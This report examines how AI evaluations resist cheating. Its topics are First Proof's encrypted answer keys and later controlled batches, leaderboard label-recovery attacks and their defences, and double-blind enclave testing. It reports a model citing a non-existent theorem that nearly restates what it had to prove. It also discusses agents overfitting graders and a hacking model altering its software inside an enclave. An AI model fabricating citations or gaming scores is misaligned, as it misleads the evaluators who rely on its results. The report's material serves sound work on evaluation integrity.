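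The evidence isn't conclusive, because encryption has to hide a message but doesn't have to stop its author from later decrypting the ciphertext to a different one.

1. The evaluator takes the answer to the toy test, 381, and a secret key, 294. Adding them digit by digit and dropping any tens gives 575, which the evaluator posts.
2. After the deadline, an honest evaluator reveals the key 294. Subtracting it digit by digit from 575 gives 381.
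3. A dishonest evaluator who now prefers 382 reveals the key 293 instead. Subtracting that from 575 gives 382.

This is a version of the one-time pad, which hides a message perfectly if the key is random and used only once. Every three-digit number is a possible decryption of 575, so the ciphertext doesn't reveal the message, but it also doesn't bind the evaluator to a particular answer.

Everyday ciphers have short keys, which makes cheating much harder when the message is long. A 256-bit key allows at most 2^256 decryptions of a given file. A five-page proof might contain 15,000 characters, or 120,000 bits, and practically all the wrong keys would turn its ciphertext into gibberish. Someone who has honestly encrypted one proof therefore can't expect to find a key that reveals a different one. This doesn't protect short answers. If the file contained a single letter, Y or N, and the cipher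 had no check for tampering, about one key in 256 would produce whichever letter the evaluator wanted.

An evaluator could also prepare to cheat in advance. In 2018, Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues showed how to construct a single file that two keys decrypt to two different images, using a standard encryption method that does check for tampering. An evaluator who didn't know whether the answer to a question was yes or no could encrypt both versions in one file and later reveal the more convenient key. Publishing a hash of the encrypted file wouldn't help, because both keys open the same file. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to publish a commitment to the proof itself.

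Mathematicians would gain little from this trick, because if the answer is yes, no valid proof of "no" exists, and experts read the proofs after their release. Binding matters more in tests whose answers outsiders can't check.

### What the encryption left open

The cipher protected only the authors' own write-ups. Once the questions were public, anyone could post a solution for a model to find. Related work, some of it very close, was also readable. Martin Hairer had posted a brief sketch of the proof for Question 1 on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof.

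The authors tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on 4 and 5 February. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, two of which held up. The authors' comments describe the answers to Questions 9 and 10 as essentially correct, and closely related results had already been published for both questions. Question 9 extends a theorem that Joe Kileel and two co-authors published in 2024, and Kileel thought any model that found and understood that paper would have a head start. The best answer came from a run in which the model was told not to search the web, but it may have seen the paper in training.

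On Question 10, the models' best answer was more efficient than Tammy Kolda's own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an existing paper. Two successes are too few to show how much the models depended on earlier work, but neither is good evidence that a model can succeed without it.

Pre-testing was another way the questions could leak. Over a few weeks, the authors had tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models, with the option to share data for training turned off. Google still kept the queries for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, and by the authors' reading of the terms, Google could keep chats for up to three years if its staff had reviewed them. OpenAI could therefore still have had the early February queries throughout the public challenge. Encrypting the proofs did not prevent this, because the authors had to send the questions in readable form.

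Human help was even harder to rule out. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the blogger siliconreckoner quotes OpenAI's explanation that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the work as a week's side project that mostly used a model still in training, and conceded that the methodology left a lot to be desired. OpenAI first judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct and later at least six, though The Sociable reports that mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of them.

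siliconreckoner considered this strictly against the rules. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules on how people engaged with the problems. Either way, a reader of the finished proof can't tell which ideas came from a person. A team can show when it finished by publishing a hash of its proofs before the answers come out, but the hash doesn't show who did the work. Scientific American noted that the companies' opaque internal efforts far outperformed their public models in this round. Better models, more human guidance or more attempts could explain the gap.

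The organisers didn't grade the submissions, so the result rests on informal agreement among mathematicians. The Harvard staff writer Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the models together solved at least six of the ten questions. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. Decrypting the answer key couldn't finish the grading, because having one proof doesn't settle whether a different argument is valid.

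### The second batch: organisers run the tests

The organisers dealt with most of these problems by controlling the test themselves. In the second batch, whose results appeared on 10 June 2026, they evaluated OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and organise their work. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that each harness ran on a fresh rented server under their control. It received all ten problems, whose human proofs now ran to as many as eight pages, and had 24 hours to return its solutions without further interaction. They describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". It wasn't fully guaranteed because the underlying models still ran on the companies' computers, where the organisers couldn't watch them.

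Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several models under zero data retention, meaning the provider agrees not to store the queries. No model solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually used. Two other problems were dropped at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and a model's search found a reference from which the other followed quickly. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which later took the test, wasn't available on these terms and so wasn't used in the screening.

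The organisers describe no encryption in the second batch. They published the problems and proofs together after testing and grading, so the answers never had to be kept secret while the questions were public. However, outsiders have to trust that the organisers did not change the problems after seeing the results. Publishing a hash of all the problems and proofs before the first run would have removed the need for that trust with very little effort. This check is more worthwhile because First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, although none of this money pays its editors or directors.

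The table matches each precaution to the exploit it makes harder. None of the changes after the first batch was cryptographic.

| Introduced in | Precaution | Exploit route | Cryptographic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | Post the proofs encrypted and withhold the key | Looking up the authors' proofs | Yes |
| First batch | Screen out questions whose answers a model finds in the literature | Copying a published result | No |
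| Second batch | Keep the questions private until after the test | Looking up solutions that other people have posted | No |
| Second batch | Run every system under the organisers' control | Human hints, or hand-picking the best of many attempts | No |
| Second batch | Test only public models, and publish the code and logs | Using internal systems that outsiders can't examine | No |
| Second batch | Pre-test under zero data retention | Early access to questions through stored queries | No |
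| Second batch | Have experts grade anonymised solutions | Passing off a wrong proof as a correct one | No |
| Third batch | Deduct points for wrong proofs | Submitting doubtful proofs and hoping they pass | No |

Thirty mathematicians graded 39 solutions labeled with animal names, with two or three referees for each solution. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The editors passed six solutions from ProofCouncil (a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), five each from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness, and one from Princeton's harness.

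A technical fault affected this ranking. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by the harness's developers, the harness has no solution to Problem 6 because OpenAI's service repeatedly timed out. The organisers obtained ChatGPT's solution to the same problem on a separate retry, and it passed. ProofCouncil relied mainly on the same model, so the organisers think it would plausibly have passed too.

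The referees also caught an exploit that a less expert grader could have missed. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the required result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the quoted statement was practically the one the model had to prove. On Problem 5, the same model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical condition that allows exceptions. This error undermined the whole proof, and the editors considered it hard for a non-expert to isolate.

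### Problem 2 and the author's earlier paper

A Möbius band is a strip with a half twist and its ends joined. In a paper published in 2025, Richard Schwartz proved that a smooth paper band must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and he had worked on it intermittently for about four. For First Proof, he posed a variant in which the strip consists of flat triangles that may stretch and shrink in prescribed ways. The limit is again √3, but his earlier theorem doesn't apply directly because it is about paper, which bends without stretching.

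Schwartz had foreseen that a system might recognise his paper as relevant, understand its argument and translate it to the new setting. He expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems passed, all by translating his proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, using its terminology and its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Princeton's harness cited the old theorem as though it applied directly, and the referees rejected its solution.

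Encrypting the new proof could not have prevented this, because the useful ideas were already in a public journal. Blocking internet access wouldn't reliably have prevented it either, since the models may have learned the paper in training. The screening removed only problems that the pre-test models could connect to an existing answer, and it did not remove Problem 2. Nature described the second batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians, but most of a problem's solution can be in the training data even when the problem itself is not.

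Whether the translation counts as an exploit depends on what the test was meant to measure. Adapting a known proof is a large part of mathematical research, and the organisers accepted the three solutions despite their poor citations. The solutions are good evidence that the systems can transfer an argument from one setting to another, but they give almost no evidence about whether a system could have found the idea that took Schwartz four years.

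The solution to Problem 5 is better evidence of originality. ProofCouncil used a different method from the human authors to prove that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium, and it established a stronger intermediate result. The referees judged the proof correct and novel. A system that had obtained the human authors' proof would have been unlikely to produce this one.

### The third batch: penalties for wrong proofs

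The third batch kept the centralised testing and blind grading. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), its ten problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages, and each system again had one attempt per question. The organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026 and published the results on 14 October.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts a problem as solved if the referees' average score for correctness is at least 0.5. It reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, a harness called MerLean solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3 (which anyone can download and run), solved none.

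The main change was the scoring. Under the earlier rules, a system lost nothing by submitting a doubtful proof, and referees could take hours to refute a polished but wrong proof. The new scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no submission. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that assigns its proof a probability p of being correct has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is better than not submitting only if p is above one half. Siege declined five problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), so it solved three of the five it attempted.

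The headline counts weaken this incentive because a wrong proof and a blank both count as unsolved. A developer who cares only about the number of problems solved still has no reason to let a system decline. Average scores would distinguish a wrong proof from a blank.

First Proof (2026) says in its press release that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if its missing solution to Problem 6 counts as correct, because the editors passed six of its solutions. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Ten problems per batch are too few to measure a change of two precisely.

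GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean had web search, so they could find earlier papers. The reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Where the citations are inadequate, an expert in the field has to work out how much of the argument had already been published.

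## Hidden test sets that report a score: how repeated submissions reveal them

First Proof gave each system one attempt at ten problems and then published the answers. Most evaluators can't replace their questions that often, so they reuse one large set of secret answers for months or years and report a score for every submission. Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests, works this way. Contestants download the test items, submit predicted labels as often as the rules allow, and see their accuracy on a public leaderboard. Even if Kaggle kept the labels on a machine that nobody could break into, contestants could work them out from the scores.

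In a contest with 10,000 yes-or-no items, a contestant can answer "no" to everything, note the score and then change the first answer to "yes". The score rises by 0.01 percentage points if the correct answer is "yes" and falls if it is "no". Repeating this for every item reveals the whole answer key in 10,001 submissions. Few contests allow that many, but a contestant can learn much of the key with fewer than a thousand.

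### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. A slightly stronger version works as follows.

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note the scores.
2. If a list scores below one half, replace every answer in it with the opposite one. A list that was 49% right becomes 51% right.
3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the lists now give, and submit the result.

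Here is the attack with three guesses on five items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| First guess | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Second guess | no | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Second guess, inverted | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Third guess | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

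Each of the three lists in the vote has two errors, but they fall mostly on different items, so the majority has only one.

On a test with n items, a random list gets half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 items. After step 2, every list is on the better side of one half, by an average of 1/√(2πn), or 0.4 points. Each list is therefore a vote that is right about 50.4% of the time on any given item. As the contestant adds votes, the expected lead of the correct answer grows in proportion to k, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √k. As long as k is well below n, the majority is right with a probability of about

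1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

With 900 submissions on 10,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.3 and the expected accuracy is 59.5%. That is 19 standard deviations above chance, so it would look like overwhelming evidence of skill on the leaderboard, but the same contestant would score 50% on new items. Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring lists instead of inverting them, which would give 56.8%.

Rounding the scores offers little protection. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack tolerates errors of up to 1/√n in each score, or one percentage point in this example. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, and by this measure that would start to matter only if the test set had more than 10 billion items. If Kaggle had rounded to whole percentage points, the contestant could have discarded every list whose score was shown as 50% and done about as well with the rest.

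Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attacker didn't need to know which ones. The final submission scored far above chance on the public leaderboard but about 50% on the other 8,000 labels. Under plausible assumptions about the secret labels, a variant of the attack with 700 submissions would have moved a contestant from about 150th to 6th place on the public leaderboard of the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million Kaggle contest in which one team made 671 submissions. The attack wouldn't have put the prize money at risk, because Kaggle chose the winners with separate labels that never affected the public scores.

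### Scores that reveal more than accuracy does

Some contests use log-loss, which rewards well-calibrated predictions. Contestants give a probability for each possible label, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the correct one. This lets an attacker work out several labels from one score.

Suppose a contestant gives odds of 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 that the answers to three items are yes, and a probability of 50% for every other item. The 50% items add the same penalty whichever label is correct. With logarithms to base 2, the three chosen items add 7.99 if all the answers are no, and each yes lowers this by 1, 2 or 4 respectively. If the three items add 2.99, the reduction is 5 = 1 + 4, so the first and third answers are yes and the second is no. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 form a superincreasing list, like the private weights of the knapsack cipher, so only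 one set of answers can produce each total. With 1,000 items and scores shown to five decimal places, smaller weights allow a contestant to recover eleven labels from each submission and all the labels from 91 submissions.

Jacob Whitehill used an attack of this kind on the first stage of a Kaggle contest in cancer screening. He reached a perfect log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants without training a system to do the task. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), he concluded that organisers should judge contestants only on items for which they have never reported a score. He had earlier shown that AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, also leaks labels. But he proved that the number of answer keys consistent with a given AUC grows exponentially with the number of items, so an attacker can't simply list them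 all.

### How many scores can stay accurate

A score on hidden items estimates how a system would do on all items from the same source. The estimate is reliable for systems chosen in advance. If an evaluator fixes a million systems and then tests them all on the same 10,000 random items, a standard bound gives a 97% chance that every score is within 3 percentage points of the true value. The majority attack produces an error of 9.5 points with 901 submissions. The first 900 don't depend on any score, so their scores are accurate. The last is an adaptive query, one chosen using earlier scores, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

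In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) proved that an evaluator with n items can accurately answer about n² adaptive queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, by adding random noise to each answer. If the evaluator reports exact averages, the number grows only in proportion to n. The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much changing one item can affect the likely answers. An analyst therefore learns too little about any single item to tailor a submission to the particular items in the set.

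Suppose the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, four times the natural variation between random lists. A displayed score above 50% is then only weak evidence that the list is better than chance. The table gives the expected accuracy of the majority attack on 10,000 items.

| Random submissions | Exact scores | Scores with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 50.8% |
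| 900 | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 57.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.4% | 73.0% |

When the noise is much larger than the natural variation, the attacker's gain is about √k/(2πτn), where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. To keep the same gain on a larger test, k has to grow with n² instead of n. The noise also makes the scores less precise, so a leaderboard with 2 points of noise can't reliably separate two systems that differ by 1 point.

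Dwork and colleagues also found a method that can answer exponentially many adaptive queries, but its running time is proportional to the number of data points that could exist, which rules it out for images or text.

### Fingerprinting codes, or how encryption helps the attacker

There is strong evidence that no fast method can do much better than adding noise to the scores. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that if one-way functions exist, no efficient score server with n samples can stay accurate on slightly more than n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2015) lowered the limit to order n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which matches what noise achieves up to logarithmic factors.

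Both proofs use fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw invented to catch film and software pirates. A studio puts a different pattern of hidden marks into each customer's copy. Pirates may compare and mix their copies, but any mark that all their copies share also appears in the mixture. A fingerprinting code arranges the marks so that the studio can trace any such mixture to at least one of the pirates.

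The attack on a score server has to trace more than one pirate, so Steinke and Ullman used an interactive version of the tracing scheme. In their illustration, a company distributes a television series and finds a pirated copy of each episode before releasing the next. It cancels the subscription of each pirate it identifies and continues until it has caught them all. In the attack, the sampled data points correspond to the pirates, and the server's answers correspond to the pirated episodes.

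1. The attacker invents a population of 2,000n members, each with a number and a secret encryption key. The server receives n of them at random, and the attacker doesn't know which.
2. Each query assigns +1 or −1 to every member, and the server has to estimate the average over the whole population.
3. For each member, the attacker keeps a running total of how well that member's values match the server's answers. Totals for members outside the sample wander around zero, while those for members inside it tend to rise.
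4. When a total passes a threshold, the attacker concludes that the member is in the sample and sets its value to 0 in all later queries.
5. Once the attacker has excluded the entire sample, the server has only zeros to work with. It can't tell whether the population average is near +1 or near −1.

The server can't avoid detection by giving answers unrelated to its sample. If everyone in the sample has the value +1, an accurate answer must be close to +1, just as a pirated episode must keep any mark that all the pirates' copies share. Steinke and Ullman proved that this weak constraint makes the answers correlate with the sample enough for the attacker to identify everyone in it.

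Encryption is necessary because a query is a program that gives a value for every member of the population, and a server that could read the whole program would compute the true average and ignore its sample. So the attacker encrypts each value with the corresponding member's key. The server has keys only for the n members of its sample, so the other values look random to it unless it can break the encryption. One-way functions are enough to build a suitable cipher. A stronger cipher makes the evaluator worse off, because hardness here protects the test-taker's queries from the evaluator, whereas elsewhere in evaluation it protects the evaluator's answers from the test-taker.

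Hardt and Ullman's earlier attack found the sampled members one at a time, using about n² queries for each, so it needed about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman reduced this by a factor of about n by tracing everyone with a single interactive code. Letting the attacker wrongly accuse up to one member in a thousand removed only another logarithmic factor.

The attack on an ordinary leaderboard needs no cryptographic assumption. Hardt and Ullman call a server natural if its answers depend only on the query's values on the server's own sample, as a plain average does. Such a server doesn't use the rest of the query, so the attacker doesn't need to hide it. Even a server with unlimited computing power fails if each data point is long enough to contain a one-time key for every value the attacker must encrypt.

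No one is likely to run this attack on a real contest. The attacker has to know the true distribution of the data, which contestants don't. With the constants in Steinke and Ullman's construction, the attack would also need about 400 trillion queries for 10,000 samples. The theorem matters because it rules out a general defence. No evaluator can efficiently guarantee accurate scores for every submission much beyond n² queries, whatever the participants do.

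### Revealing less than a score

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for each team's best submission. Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, therefore displays a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the displayed score can change only about 20 times. Recording when it changed and to what value takes a few hundred bits, even after 1,000 submissions, so the team can't learn much about 10,000 hidden labels.

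Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Because k appears only inside the logarithm, extra submissions barely raise this bound. But the guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, even the best choice of margin guarantees only that the error is below about 16 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The Ladder did much better in their simulation, where the majority attack gained no more than the luckiest random guess would be expected to gain, about 2.6 points for 1,000 guesses on 4,000 items.

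A team whose system has really improved by less than the margin gets no credit and doesn't learn that it improved. Blum and Hardt therefore designed a version that sets the margin with a rough test of statistical significance. They applied it to 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. In the top ten, it swapped two entries on the final leaderboard and reordered three on the public one, and the differences were not statistically significant.

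The guarantee for a Ladder that tracks each team's best score assumes that nobody has more than one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the error to order n^(−0.4), where n is the number of test items, by adding randomness. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the error from 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points for 10,000 items. The paper also showed that any further improvement would mean progress on the general problem of adaptive queries, where researchers had been stuck for years.

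*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a different defence, the reusable holdout, which needs a public training set as well as the hidden items. For each submission, the server compares the system's accuracy on the two sets. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold, such as one point plus some noise, the server reports the training accuracy, which the participant could already calculate. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. When the budget runs out, the server stops answering.

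This server can answer exponentially many queries, as long as the number that overfit the training data stays below order n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a proposal for checking scientific hypotheses, describes that cap as a limitation. The constants are a bigger problem for benchmarks. To keep 1,000 answers accurate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires nearly 7 million hidden items for each overfitting query the cap allows. Large neural networks also tend to fit their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every submission would count toward the cap.

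An evaluator who gives up numerical scores can get a useful guarantee with far fewer test items. Dwork and colleagues analysed a server that answers only yes or no and closes after a fixed number of yeses. Suppose it tells participants whether a system beats a threshold accuracy, and closes after five passes or 1,000 attempts. There are at most 1,000^5, or 10^15, possible histories of answers. For a system fixed in advance whose true accuracy is at least 5 points below the threshold, the chance of passing on 10,000 random items is at most e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22. Multiplying this by the number of histories and the number of attempts gives a chance of less than 0.02% that any such system ever passes, however participants choose their submissions. Participants who fail don't learn how far below the threshold they scored.

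The simplest defence is still the one Kaggle used for its prizes, a second set of labels reserved for the final ranking. If the organisers use it only once, on systems chosen beforehand, the ordinary statistical guarantees hold. But once they have published the scores and contestants have begun to learn from them, the organisers can't reuse those labels in the next contest.

### Why human contestants rarely overfit

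In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence of inflated scores, because scores on its public leaderboards were often higher than on the final test. Larger studies later found much less inflation than one might expect on old benchmarks, given how easy the majority attack is.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for about a decade. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and those that did better on the old test had slightly larger leads on the new one. If the drop had come from researchers fitting their systems to the old test, the leads of the later, higher-scoring systems should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that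 the new images were probably a little harder. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The theorems concern the worst possible participant, so these results don't contradict them. Real contestants mostly use the leaderboard to check whether their latest idea has clearly improved on their previous best. Blum and Hardt pointed out that they are in effect running the Ladder on themselves, since they ignore the small differences that the majority attack exploits. Good systems also tend to make the same mistakes. In the photo quality contest, the scores of the top 50 submissions rose and fell together when Blum and Hardt split the test items in different ways, so choosing among them revealed little about individual labels.

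People can also overfit without bad intentions. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an analyst who combines many measurements into one index. She checks whether each measurement is positive or negative on average in her sample, then adds the positive ones and subtracts the negative ones. With 900 measurements of pure noise on 10,000 people, her index will still appear to average about a quarter of a standard deviation above zero. Her procedure is mathematically close to the majority attack, but many analysts would consider it a sensible first step.

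### Agents that optimise the score

AI agents resemble the theorem's adversary more than most human contestants do. An agent with access to a grader may be able to make 671 submissions in a day, while the team in the Heritage contest had two years. It can also make use of small differences in score. Some standard optimisation methods make many random changes to a system and then move it towards the changes that scored better. This combines weak signals from many scores, as the majority attack does, even if nobody designed the method to cheat. Training a model on rewards from a fixed set of hidden tests raises the same concern, because every reward influences later submissions.

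Automated search can overfit, but the evidence so far does not show that agents use anything as elaborate as a fingerprinting code. In the CapBencher experiments, feedback from scores alone pushed some merged models above the ceiling for honest systems. In 2025, Edan Toledo and colleagues at Meta studied agents that searched for good solutions to Kaggle problems. The agents chose their final entries by their scores on validation data they had reused throughout the search, and would have won noticeably more medals if they had chosen by the final test. Some of that gap comes from ordinary noise in the validation scores, but a longer search gives an agent more chances to select a lucky result. The 2019 studies offer little reassurance about agents because almost all their data came from systems that people had chosen.

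### Twenty-seven private variants

Participants can also inflate a score without adaptive queries, by choosing which result to publish. Chatbot Arena, which has no answer key to steal, ranks language models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few companies had privately tested many variants there and published only the best result. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

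Choosing the best of 27 noisy scores overstates performance even if all the variants are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 rating points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to limit the number of private variants and to stop companies from withdrawing scores.

The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any company could test variants before release. They argued that picking the variant people like best is a legitimate way to improve a product. They also pointed out that a model keeps collecting votes after its release, which corrects for a lucky start.

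New votes remove the luck from a model's score if the ranking gives them enough weight and the company releases the variant it tested. Meta first entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. When the Arena added the version that Meta had released for download, it ranked 32nd.

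## Double-blind evaluation: hiding the questions from the model's owner

Kaggle keeps its labels secret but gives every contestant the test items. A safety test of a language model has to keep the items secret too, because a developer who has the questions can train the model to handle exactly those. This is difficult with a proprietary model because the evaluator normally sends each question to the developer's servers, which have to read it to answer it, and the developer may later train on the questions. *TRUCE* cites a review of published research in which 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. The leaks came to about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks.

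A developer can promise not to keep the questions, as in First Proof's pre-tests under zero data retention, but the evaluator can't check the promise. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. Developers rarely agree to this, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without having paid for the training. The joint technical report *Double Blind Evals* states that no outside evaluator is known to have received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

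*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind and its partners designed so that the evaluator never saw the model's weights and Google never saw the questions. The weights and the questions both went into a secure enclave, a processor mode that encrypts memory and signs a record of the software it is running.

### A small Gemini model and unused prompts

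The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, ran the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had released in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, which keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed. The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test using its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides.

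Nobody published a score from the pilot. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence and took no payment. The pilot therefore gives outsiders evidence about the method but not about the model's safety. It went further than a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had any secrets at risk.

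### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* starts from a secret number that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from this number, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check whether a signature was made with that key.

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. The processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The party that rents the machine can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
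2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to PySyft. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The processor signs the measurements. This signed report is the attestation. It includes a random number chosen by whoever asked for it, which shows that the report is new, and a public key that the enclave has just created, so that the two sides can encrypt data for the enclave.
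4. Each side checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If any of them differs, it sends nothing.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secret material, in one case the weights and in the other the prompts. Either side may hide parts of its code from the other.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
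7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients agreed in advance, and shuts down. The memory key disappears with it.

The comparison in step 4 needs reproducible builds. A hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what that program does. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, bit for bit, anyone can compile it, hash the result and compare it with the hash in the report. Only one honest person needs to do this to expose a substituted program.

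Step 6 addresses how an evaluator can approve code that must stay hidden. In Andrew Yao's millionaires' problem, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Only their numbers are secret, so they can agree on a short public program, check that the enclave is running it, and each send in a number. In an evaluation, the code that runs the model may also be a trade secret, and the evaluator can hardly approve code it can't read. *Double Blind Evals* proposes to let hidden code call only functions on an approved list. For instance, a hidden line may add or multiply tables of numbers but can't open a network connection. A tool called syft-restrict checks that code follows this rule when a party uploads it.

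The approved list controls which functions the code can call, but information can also leave through the output. If Google received the model's answers, hidden code could copy the questions into them. The pilot prevented this by letting only AVERI decrypt the answers. Timing is harder to control. Hidden code could in principle run slightly longer to signal a 1 than a 0, and the machine's owner can see how busy it is. At one bit per second, a 200-character prompt would take less than half an hour to send.

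The published design releases only aggregate scores, whereas in the pilot AVERI's staff graded the individual answers themselves. The model's owner can learn much less about the questions from an aggregate score than from a score for each one, but an owner who collects enough aggregate scores can still learn something about the questions, as happens with leaderboards.

*Double Blind Evals* also speculates that enclaves could help to test models with advanced hacking skills, because if such a model altered its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the procedure above measures software as it loads, so it would not necessarily detect later changes. The same report warns that an administrator able to log in to an enclave could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. A model that found a flaw in the running software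 could presumably do the same. Detecting this would require measuring the software throughout the test, or some other form of monitoring.

### Where Google stayed in the chain

The pilot did not fully follow the design. Rebuilding Gemini from open-source components alone would have taken too much engineering, so the pilot kept some Google code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the operating system inside the enclave is public, but each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce the builds. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

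Google owned the model, the machine and the service that verified the machine. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but AVERI had to trust Google for part of the proof. An independent cloud provider and verification service would have removed much of this dependence on Google.

The computing overhead was low. *Double Blind Evals* puts it at under 5%, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. *TRUCE* reports separate measurements for an H100. Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023, took 0.05354 seconds per sample in an enclave and 0.05298 outside it, a difference of about 1%. For BERT, a much smaller model, the difference was 18%, or only a quarter of a millisecond.

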